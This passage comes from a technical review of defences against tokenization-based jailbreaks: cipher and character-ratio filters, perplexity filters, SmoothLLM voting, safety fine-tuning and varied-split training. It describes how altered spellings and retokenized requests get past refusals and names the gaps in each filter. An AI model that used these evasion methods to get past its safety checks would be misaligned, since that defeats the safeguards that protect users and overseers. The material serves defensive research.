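A language model could use the context to work out which spaces belong. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. They were trying to remove the unreadable suffixes that GCG adds, not to repair broken words. They report that paraphrasing works well in most settings but sometimes makes answers worse, and they recommend it mainly for prompts that a detector has already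 flagged. Paraphrasing would repair broken words only if the paraphrasing model recognized them, and the small models that Li and colleagues tested often didn't.

### Counting characters per token

A service can also check for disguised text without trying to restore the original. BPE gives common strings long tokens, so disguised text usually needs more and shorter ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and blocking the prompt if the result is too low. This check adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

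GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Replacing each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so it accepts the original and blocks the enciphered version.

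They tested the method with 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, disguising each one in five ways: this cipher, reversed text, digits for letters, base64 and binary code. They tried four tokenizers, with thresholds from 2.69 for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. The filter classified 99.7 to 99.9 percent of all the prompts correctly. They apparently chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This probably matters less than the choice of prompts, because they had only a single number to set and many prompts to set it on.

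Zychlinski and Kainan don't give a separate false alarm rate, but their figures allow an estimate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6 percent for each of four very different disguises. The most likely explanation is that the filter caught nearly all the disguised prompts and misclassified the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, and if each comparison used equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts, about 0.8 percent of ordinary prompts caused false alarms. The same calculation gives 0.4 percent for Llama 3.2 and 1.2 percent for Gemma 3.

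### What the character count misses

None of the five disguises adds spaces inside words, and text with a few such spaces can easily pass the filter. Suppose a tokenizer gives each word in "Water the garden before breakfast" one token. The sentence has 33 characters and 5 tokens, a ratio of 6.6. "Wa ter the gar den before break fast" has 36 characters, and if each piece is one token, the ratio is 4.5. Even with 12 tokens it would be 3.0, still above all four thresholds. Each space adds a character as well as a token, which makes the drop smaller. The filter would catch the sentence if it had a space after every letter, because 57 characters in 29 tokens gives a ratio of about 2.0.

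The filter is no better at detecting retokenization. Both [peng, uin] and [p, enguin] average 3.5 characters per token, and if the filter runs its own tokenizer on the text, it doesn't check the submitted split.

Ordinary text can also have a low ratio. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the number 8492079913 into four tokens, which is 2.5 characters per token and below the Llama threshold of 2.71. A message containing only a phone number would therefore set off the filter. Code might too, since it has many brackets, operators and short variable names. A rare surname could also set it off if sent alone, though it should have little effect on the ratio of a long sentence. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test code or names separately, so their false alarm rate may not apply to a programming assistant or a customer database.

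For prompts that are only partly disguised, they propose calculating the ratio over a small moving window, five tokens wide in their example, which makes short passages matter more. They show this working on one prompt but give no accuracy figure. The phone number followed by a full stop would fill such a window with 11 characters, a ratio of 2.2. A prompt of 500 tokens contains 496 windows, so even a very low false alarm rate per window could block many long, harmless prompts.

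The method works much worse for Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. To recognize such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add the GPT-2 tokenizer, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese character. Their program decodes each token separately and divides the total length of the results by the length of the text. For English, this ratio is 1. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one symbol, so the ratio is at least 2.

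This identifies prompts that the filter should not hold to the usual threshold, but it leaves disguised Chinese and Arabic unchecked. The researchers set that case aside because they know of no firm evidence that such attacks succeed. *SinoGlyphBench* has since found that altered characters make models worse at moderating Chinese text. The filter can also wrongly flag ordinary text in languages other than English that use the Latin alphabet. Basque, for example, would usually score close to 1 on the GPT-2 test, so the filter would apply the English threshold, although tokenizers often split Basque words into more pieces than English ones.

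### Measuring how improbable the text is

An older filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, its logarithm is

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token after reading the earlier ones. Unreadable text has a high perplexity because the model expects almost none of it.

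Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without an adversarial suffix, so all of those requests passed. The filter caught all or nearly all the requests with GCG suffixes on five models. But it also flagged about 6 percent of ordinary instructions, or 9 percent when it measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens. They call dropping one harmless request in ten untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

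An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text with low perplexity. When the researchers did this, nearly all the attacks passed the ordinary filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one. Li and colleagues' space search already constrains perplexity by rejecting any space that would raise it by 50 percent or more. That should make the altered requests harder to detect, although several smaller increases could still add up.

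Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate their ordinary prompts from their disguised ones, but perplexity and characters per token together did. They calculated perplexity with small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters because a filter has to use little compute. A larger model might separate the prompts better.

### A Unigram tokenizer in front of another classifier

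Schulz and colleagues designed a preprocessing step for classifiers that TokenBreak can fool, and it doesn't require retraining them. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. If a token is in the classifier's own vocabulary, the classifier receives that token's ID. Otherwise, the classifier's usual tokenizer splits it further. For "hidiot", Unigram produces [h, idiot], so the classifier receives "idiot" as one token instead of "hid" and "iot".

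The table shows how often TokenBreak succeeded before and after they added this step:

| Classifier | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | Prompt injection | 2.09% | 0% |
| BPE | Spam | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| BPE | Toxicity | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| WordPiece | Prompt injection | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| WordPiece | Spam | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| WordPiece | Toxicity | 76.05% | 22.93% |

The average fell from 33.09 to 12.63 percent, but nearly all of the improvement came from the WordPiece classifiers, whose average fell from 55.6 to 17.6 percent. The average for the BPE classifiers fell only from 10.5 to 7.7 percent, and the spam classifier barely improved.

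The way each vocabulary marks the start of a word may explain the difference. WordPiece stores "idiot" at the start of a word as plain "idiot", so the lookup finds the form most common in the classifier's training data. A BPE vocabulary usually stores the same word with a space in front, as "_idiot". After the h is split off, the program looks for "idiot" without the space, which is either a much rarer token or not in the vocabulary. Schulz and colleagues don't test this.

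With this step, the classifier receives splits that its own tokenizer would not have chosen, even for some ordinary words, and unfamiliar splits can reduce a model's accuracy. Schulz and colleagues report results only for harmful samples, so it is unknown whether the step causes more false alarms. They also don't say whether they searched again for letters that fool the protected classifiers, as an attacker who knows about the step could, or reused the old altered texts. Spaces and hyphens inside words would still get past the step.

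### Random changes as a defence

Some defences randomly change a prompt to break an attack. This works best when the attack depends on an exact sequence of tokens, as GCG's does. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried retokenizing prompts with BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random. The text stays the same, but the attack suffix is no longer split into the tokens the attacker optimized.

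The same step also changes how the harmful request is split. Random splits weakened refusals in Geh and colleagues' test on one request, so this defence could make a plain harmful request more likely to succeed while it protects against GCG. Against retokenization, it replaces the attacker's chosen split with a random one, whereas re-encoding the text would restore the canonical split.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes characters instead. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly inserts or replaces a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a program checks whether each answer is a jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict. The idea came from the finding that changing 10 percent of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1 percent.

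The vote explains both the strength of the method and its main weakness here. If each of $N$ copies independently has a probability $\alpha$ of getting a safe answer, the chance that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the result is 99.4 percent when $\alpha = 0.8$ but 37 percent when $\alpha = 0.4$, which is slightly worse than asking once. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so the defence helps only if most copies are safe after the random changes.

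Randomly changing characters in a prompt usually works against GCG, because the changes destroy the adversarial suffix and leave a readable harmful request. A request with broken words has no suffix to destroy, and random changes may break up more of its words. Best-of-N jailbreaking uses similar changes to get past refusals. Li and colleagues made ten copies of each of 50 prompts, with 10 percent of the characters changed. Llama-3.1-8B refused the majority of copies for 88 percent of the prompts, compared with only 50 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. On Qwen, the logit gap averaged 8.9 for the copies it refused and −0.5 for the others.

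### How the denominator changes SmoothLLM's results

Li and colleagues also measured harmful answers on 200 HarmBench requests and report the results in two ways. One counts only requests that the model refused in plain form. The other counts all 200 and treats every request the model did not refuse in plain form as a failure of the defence. The baseline is the success rate of the Best-of-N attack without a defence.

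| Model | Refused in plain form | Baseline | SmoothLLM, refused requests only | SmoothLLM, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 | 37.0% | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 104 | 35.0% | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 168 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 179 | 8.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 143 | 14.0% | 16.8% | 40.5% |

SmoothLLM has a lower rate than the baseline on every model except Gemma by the first count, but only on Llama by the second. Compared with the best version of DPO training on altered requests, SmoothLLM's rates are lower on all five models by the first count (the paper's text gives three), but higher on four of the five by the second.

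The results for Mistral explain the difference. SmoothLLM failed on 21 of the 104 requests that Mistral had refused, or 20.2 percent. Counting the other 96 requests as failures gives 117 out of 200, or 58.5 percent. Li and colleagues argue that the second count better reflects what users receive, because their program never applied SmoothLLM to those 96 requests.

But Robey and colleagues define SmoothLLM as changing every prompt, without first checking how the model answers the original. The 96 requests therefore did not test the method and should not count as its failures. A missing refusal also does not prove that an answer was harmful. The full Best-of-N attack produced at least partly harmful answers to only 70 of the 200 requests. The first count errs in the other direction because it leaves out the requests on which Mistral was weakest. If SmoothLLM had processed all 200, the attackers'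 success rate could have been anywhere between 10.5 and 58.5 percent.

SmoothLLM reduced over-refusal on four models, for example from 11.2 to 7.2 percent on Mistral, but raised it from 7.2 to 9.6 percent on Llama. Li and colleagues think the vote cancels out occasional mistaken refusals. The random changes may instead weaken refusals of harmless and harmful requests alike.

Each extra copy also requires another answer from the model, and the character changes can harm ordinary use. Robey and colleagues acknowledge a small but "non-negligible" loss of performance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticizes character changes more strongly, arguing that they can make ordinary questions unintelligible to the model. It proposes changes that keep the meaning instead, which could also avoid breaking up more words.

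### Adding a reminder to the prompt

Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the text that a service places before the user's message, without changing the request. In Li and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate from 37.0 to 11.0 percent, and the search for well-placed spaces no longer turned any refusals into answers. But over-refusal rose from 7.2 to 25.6 percent. Llama Guard 3, used as an input filter, lowered the attack success rate by about as much with far less over-refusal.

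## Training on varied splits, and other changes to the model

Most input filters can't undo spaces inside words, but a developer can instead try to change the model so that it still refuses harmful requests when their words are split in unfamiliar ways. Public safety data seems to contain no deliberately broken-up requests, so an obvious remedy is to add some, each paired with a refusal. Li and colleagues tried this on five models. The attack became much less effective on two of them, but both then refused about two-thirds of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

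### Two ways to teach a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answer to each request more probable. DPO instead compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and tries to lower this number, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_+$ the refusal and $y_-$ the harmful answer. $\pi$ denotes probabilities from the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ denotes those from the model before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer. Li and colleagues expected this comparison to repair refusals selectively, whereas supervised training might just make the model refuse more requests of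 every kind.

They collected 5,384 harmful requests for training and paired them with refusals in five styles. For DPO, the rejected answers were the model's own harmful answers to altered requests. In half of the training sets, they rewrote 50 percent of the harmful requests with the same kinds of change the attack uses, such as added spaces, scrambled letters and digits for letters. This should favour the defence, because the model has then seen every kind of change in the attack.

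The refusals in the training data had to be explicit. In a pilot, the researchers trained models on the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the public safety datasets, and the models then refused only 8 to 17 percent of harmful requests. The preferred answer in that dataset is often just the less harmful of two.

The full experiment has 68 combinations of model and training settings, with 55 trained models. Most vary the training method, the number of examples (200, 500 or 1,000), whether half of the examples are ordinary helpful answers, and whether the harmful requests include altered ones. The others test more models, learning rates and random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training.

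### What the training changed

The table compares the models before and after training on 1,000 examples, including altered requests. Half of the examples were helpful. As in the Llama Guard 3 test, the measures are attack success on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 200 random alterations of each, and over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Attack success before | After DPO | After supervised training | Over-refusal before | After DPO | After supervised training |
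|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

DPO hardly changed over-refusal, but it didn't reliably reduce attack success. Its best result was on Mistral, so Li and colleagues repeated that training four times with different seeds and 438 pairs of answers. Attack success was 20, 22, 25 and 37 percent. The average of 26 percent is clearly below the original 35, so DPO probably helps on Mistral, but a developer who trains the model only once can't rely on getting a reduction.

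More data did not help Llama or Qwen-2.5, the other two models for which the researchers could collect enough pairs. With larger training sets, attack success averaged 35.8 to 40.8 percent on Llama and 12.7 percent on Qwen-2.5. The researchers had only 438 pairs for Qwen-3 and 628 for Gemma, and they draw no conclusion about DPO on those models.

Supervised training gave the largest reductions in attack success, on Llama and Gemma, but it also greatly increased over-refusal. On Gemma, attack success fell from 14 to 1.5 percent, while over-refusal rose from 6.0 to 66.8 percent. The paper counts Mistral as a third success, but the case for this is weak. Attack success on Mistral fell by only 4.5 points, less than the differences between judge models, and over-refusal nearly tripled.

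Lighter training worked better for Llama. After supervised training on 200 examples, attack success was 29.5 percent and over-refusal was 8.4 percent. This is a modest gain with little downside, but it comes from a single setting chosen for its good result.

### Telling repair from general refusal

A low attack success rate could mean that a model recognizes broken words or that it refuses nearly everything. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues searched for effective places to insert spaces in 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless XSTest prompts, before and after training. They then measured the share of positive logit gaps that the inserted spaces could turn negative in each set.

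If training repairs refusals selectively, the search should flip fewer gaps on harmful requests and about as many as before on harmless ones. If the model has become generally unwilling, the search should fail more often on both. The researchers called a result general refusal when both shares fell by at least 30 percentage points. These are the changes after supervised training on 1,000 examples:

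| Model | Altered requests in training | Change on harmful requests | Change on harmless prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −55 | −68 | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −49 | −55 | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | −72 | −91 | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | −33 | −33 | 32.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | −25 | −13 | 31.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | Yes | −24 | +3 | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | −94 | −87 | 66.8% |

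Llama, Mistral and Gemma clearly meet the definition of general refusal. No DPO model did.

A fall on both sets could also come from a real improvement in recognizing broken words. The XSTest prompts contain many of the same alarming words as harmful requests, so a model that recognized those words when broken would also keep its mistaken refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the over-refusal rates come from prompts with ordinary spelling.

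In the two rows for Llama, training without any altered requests made the search fail almost as often as training with them, and over-refusal was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that adding fragmented requests is necessary but not sufficient for a repair. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but don't show that it is necessary, since most of the change on Llama happened without it.

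Qwen-3 looks like the exception only in the test with spaces, where the share fell on harmful requests alone. When the researchers repeated the test with digits in place of letters, both shares fell by more than 20 points. Attack success also hardly changed, falling from 17 of the 200 requests to 15.

The results for Mistral show a weakness in the paired test. With supervised training, the share of harmful requests that the search could flip fell from 94 to 22 percent, but random alterations still succeeded on 30.5 percent. In the version with digits, the search flipped 2.0 percent of the gaps on harmless prompts, which is possible only if at least 49 of the 50 prompts had a positive gap. Mistral refused far fewer harmless prompts than that, so the gap overstated how often it would refuse.

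All of these models were fine-tuned the same way, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at a rank of 16. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training all the weights, or using many more examples, might allow a more selective repair. The tests also covered only English and models of four to eight billion parameters.

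### Training on random splits of the same text

Retokenization calls for different training data, in which the same text is split into tokens in varying ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training helps a model answer questions correctly when someone retokenizes them.

They began with StochasTok, an existing method that picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text, and repeats this a chosen number of times. StochasTok can't produce some splits. For example, if "revolution" is one token and the vocabulary also contains "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", it can't produce [re, vol, ution], because the first replacement would need one of the two missing tokens.

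Steger and colleagues added two methods that cover more splits. StochasTok-Uni can produce every split inside a canonical token. Uniform-K uses the decision diagram from *Adversarial Tokenization* to draw from all splits at a chosen distance, including those that cross canonical boundaries. For example, only Uniform-K could turn [p, enguin] into [peng, uin].

The main test used the one-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 and multiple-choice questions about words, such as which of four words is the shortest. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 10,000 such questions, each split in ten random ways, then tested it on new questions. In the table, 0.1 means one split for every ten canonical tokens and 1 means one split per token.

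| Splits used in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Change in points, random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| Uniform-K, 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok, 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K, 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform-K, 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

Training on varied splits removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. The researchers then used the greedy search of Geh and colleagues to look for the split most likely to produce a wrong answer. The canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94 to 6.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy of the model trained with Uniform-K fell only to 69.6 percent.

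Steger and colleagues' follow-up suggests that their methods have an advantage because they reach more splits, though the researchers partly credit drawing every split with equal probability. When they let StochasTok cut a token into three at once, so that it could reach more splits, the model resisted stronger attacks better. Making the probabilities equal without adding new splits brought no significant improvement.

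These gains may be unusually large because the training and test questions have the same form and are about letters. Zheng and colleagues found that finer splits can help with such tasks even without special training. Most importantly, the study that reported these gains did not measure refusals. It used a base model with no safety training, which rarely refused requests to begin with.

Training a model to understand unusual splits could even help an attacker. If a chat model learns to answer ordinary questions in any split but learns to refuse only from examples with canonical tokens, it may follow a retokenized harmful request more accurately and still not refuse. A fair test would train a chat model on varied splits of harmful requests paired with refusals, then measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

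### A mathematical bound, and its gap

Steger and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. For a simplified one-layer model $f$, they bound how much the output can change between two splits $s_1$ and $s_2$ of one text:

$$\|f(s_1) - f(s_2)\| \le C\sqrt{k}$$

Here $k$ is the distance between the splits and $C$ depends on the size of the model's weights. In the proof, changing one token alters one column in a table of token identities by $\sqrt{2}$, so changing $k$ tokens alters the table by at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The later parts of the model multiply this change by at most a constant.

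The proof assumes that each change stays in its own column. Splitting the first of ten tokens in two shifts the other nine by one place, so nearly every column changes even though the distance is only 2. The bound also accounts for training only through the size of the weights. Measurements on the fine-tuned Llama model are better evidence of training's effect. After training on varied splits, different splits of a common word produced more similar hidden states, especially in deeper layers.

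### What varied training costs

Fine-tuning on varied splits did not clearly hurt performance on the word questions, where canonical accuracy stayed between 92.8 and 96.2 percent. Pretraining on varied splits did hurt performance on canonical text in a test by Steger and colleagues, who pretrained a very small model of 50 million parameters and measured its perplexity on new text. With varied training, perplexity fell from 475 to 30 on moderately split text but rose from 30 to 53 on canonical text.

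The drawback arises because a model in pretraining predicts the same tokens it reads. If its text is split randomly, the model must spread probability over many ways of splitting the next word. Fine-tuning avoids this because a developer can split the question randomly and leave the answer in canonical tokens.

Changing only the prompt also helped. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B five solved word questions before each new one, without any training. Under the adversarial search, accuracy was 18.8 percent when the examples had canonical splits and 50.4 percent when StochasTok had split them. On six ordinary benchmarks, ten examples with fully random splits raised accuracy on randomly split questions by only about 1 to 5 points, and on one benchmark, accuracy on canonically split questions fell by 6 points.

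### Training in English, testing in other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi tested a similar remedy on ordinary science questions. They fine-tuned a model, apparently Qwen3-8B, on 1,116 English questions and tested it in all 27 languages in their study. Their best training set had 30 copies of each question, with canonical splits, single characters and random splits of steadily increasing length. For comparison, they trained the model on 30 identical canonical copies of each question.

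| Training | Canonical | Random splits | Single characters | Relative loss, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training in English raised average accuracy across the languages. Ghosh and Jyothi present this as a transfer of robustness, but most of the gain also appeared when the model trained on identical copies of the questions, so it came from additional training on the questions. Varied splits added only about one point of accuracy on randomly split questions. Although the model improved at science questions, it was hardly less sensitive to tokenization, since random splits reduced its accuracy by the same share as before training.

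The gains on word questions may have been larger because of the training itself. Steger and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high and about three times as many training examples, and their model had more accuracy to recover. Ghosh and Jyothi didn't measure refusals either, so it is unknown whether refusals learned from varied English requests would carry over to other languages.

### Why one kind of robustness may not bring the other

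Training a model on every split of "penguin" does not cover altered versions such as "peng uin" or "p3nguin", because every split still spells the original text. A typical BPE tokenizer turns "peng uin" into tokens such as "peng" and "_uin". No split of "penguin" contains "_uin", because the original word has no space in it, and no split contains the 3 in "p3nguin".

Some benefit might carry over, since both kinds of change produce short tokens. Steger and colleagues tested their 50-million-parameter model on TokSuite, a set of questions that are sensitive to tokenization. Pretraining on varied splits raised accuracy on text with neighbouring-key typos from 29 to 41 percent, and on spelled-out text from 27 to 47 percent. It lowered accuracy on contractions from 59 to 41 percent, and overall accuracy from 37.5 to 36.2 percent. The subsets appear to be small (29 and 41 percent would match 12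 and 17 correct answers out of 41), so the individual changes are uncertain.

Li and colleagues trained on requests with altered characters, but they passed these requests through the ordinary tokenizer, so the model saw the new text only in its canonical tokenization. A defence against both altered characters and non-canonical tokenization would probably need training examples of both.

### Reasoning before answering

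Letting Qwen-3-4B reason before it answered cut the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3 out of 200 altered requests. Li and colleagues also examined 154 reasoning traces. In 99 percent of the refusals, the model reconstructed the altered text and reasoned explicitly about safety.

The counts are small and come from one model, and asking models without built-in reasoning to analyse each request first didn't help reliably.

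Reasoning restores a model's ability to understand requests as well as its ability to refuse them. With reasoning, Qwen-3-4B understood and refused one garbled request that it had called unclear without reasoning. A model with weaker safety training might understand the request and answer it.

Reasoning should help with retokenized requests in a similar way, because models mostly write canonical tokens even after reading an unusual split. Geh and colleagues attacked models without built-in reasoning, so their results can't confirm this. Reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive, and someone who runs an open model can often switch it off.

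### Putting safety into pretraining

Geh and colleagues ask whether safety should be taught during pretraining, but they did not test this. If a model learned to refuse from as much text as it learned the rest of its knowledge, its refusals might carry over to other splits as well as that knowledge does.

The proposal is more promising against inserted characters than against retokenization, because pretraining text already includes messy spelling but no non-canonical sequences. A developer could add such sequences, but the rise in perplexity in the 50-million-parameter model suggests that this would make a model worse at predicting text. Without them, the developer would be relying on scale alone to extend refusals to non-canonical sequences.

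Over-refusal could also become harder to correct. If a model learns from the start to associate certain words with refusal, more exposure might strengthen its reliance on those words, which is what makes it refuse harmless prompts. The training text would have to include many harmless uses of the same words. Testing this properly requires pretraining at least two models that differ only in their safety data, which costs far more than the fine-tuning experiments described here.

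### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary of word pieces, so its basic vocabulary needs only 256 entries. "Penguin" is always the same seven bytes in the same order. An attacker cannot retokenize text for such a model because there is only one way to split it.

Inserted characters still reach the model. "Peng uin" is eight bytes instead of seven, and a look-alike letter from another alphabet has different bytes from the letter it imitates. The damage is more local than with BPE, because the other bytes stay the same. That may be why the character-based hate-speech detectors in Gröndahl and colleagues' study coped with added spaces, although removing all the spaces made them do much worse.

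Whether a byte-level chat model refuses an altered request still depends on its training. If its safety data contains only clean spelling, it may not have learned to refuse a request containing "gar den" as it would one containing "garden". It could then depend on familiar byte sequences much as other models depend on familiar tokens.

Reading bytes also makes inputs longer. "Water the garden before breakfast" has 33 bytes and might be 5 tokens. In a standard design, attention compares every pair of positions, so the number of comparisons would grow about 44-fold. Grouping bytes inside the model reduces the number of comparisons, but if the grouping depends on the text, an added character can change the groups.

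Li and colleagues also suggest improved versions of BPE, including some that try to split words into their meaningful parts, but they didn't test these or byte-level models. A better merge list could make an added letter less disruptive, but it wouldn't help with an added space if the tokenizer still splits the text at spaces before merging.
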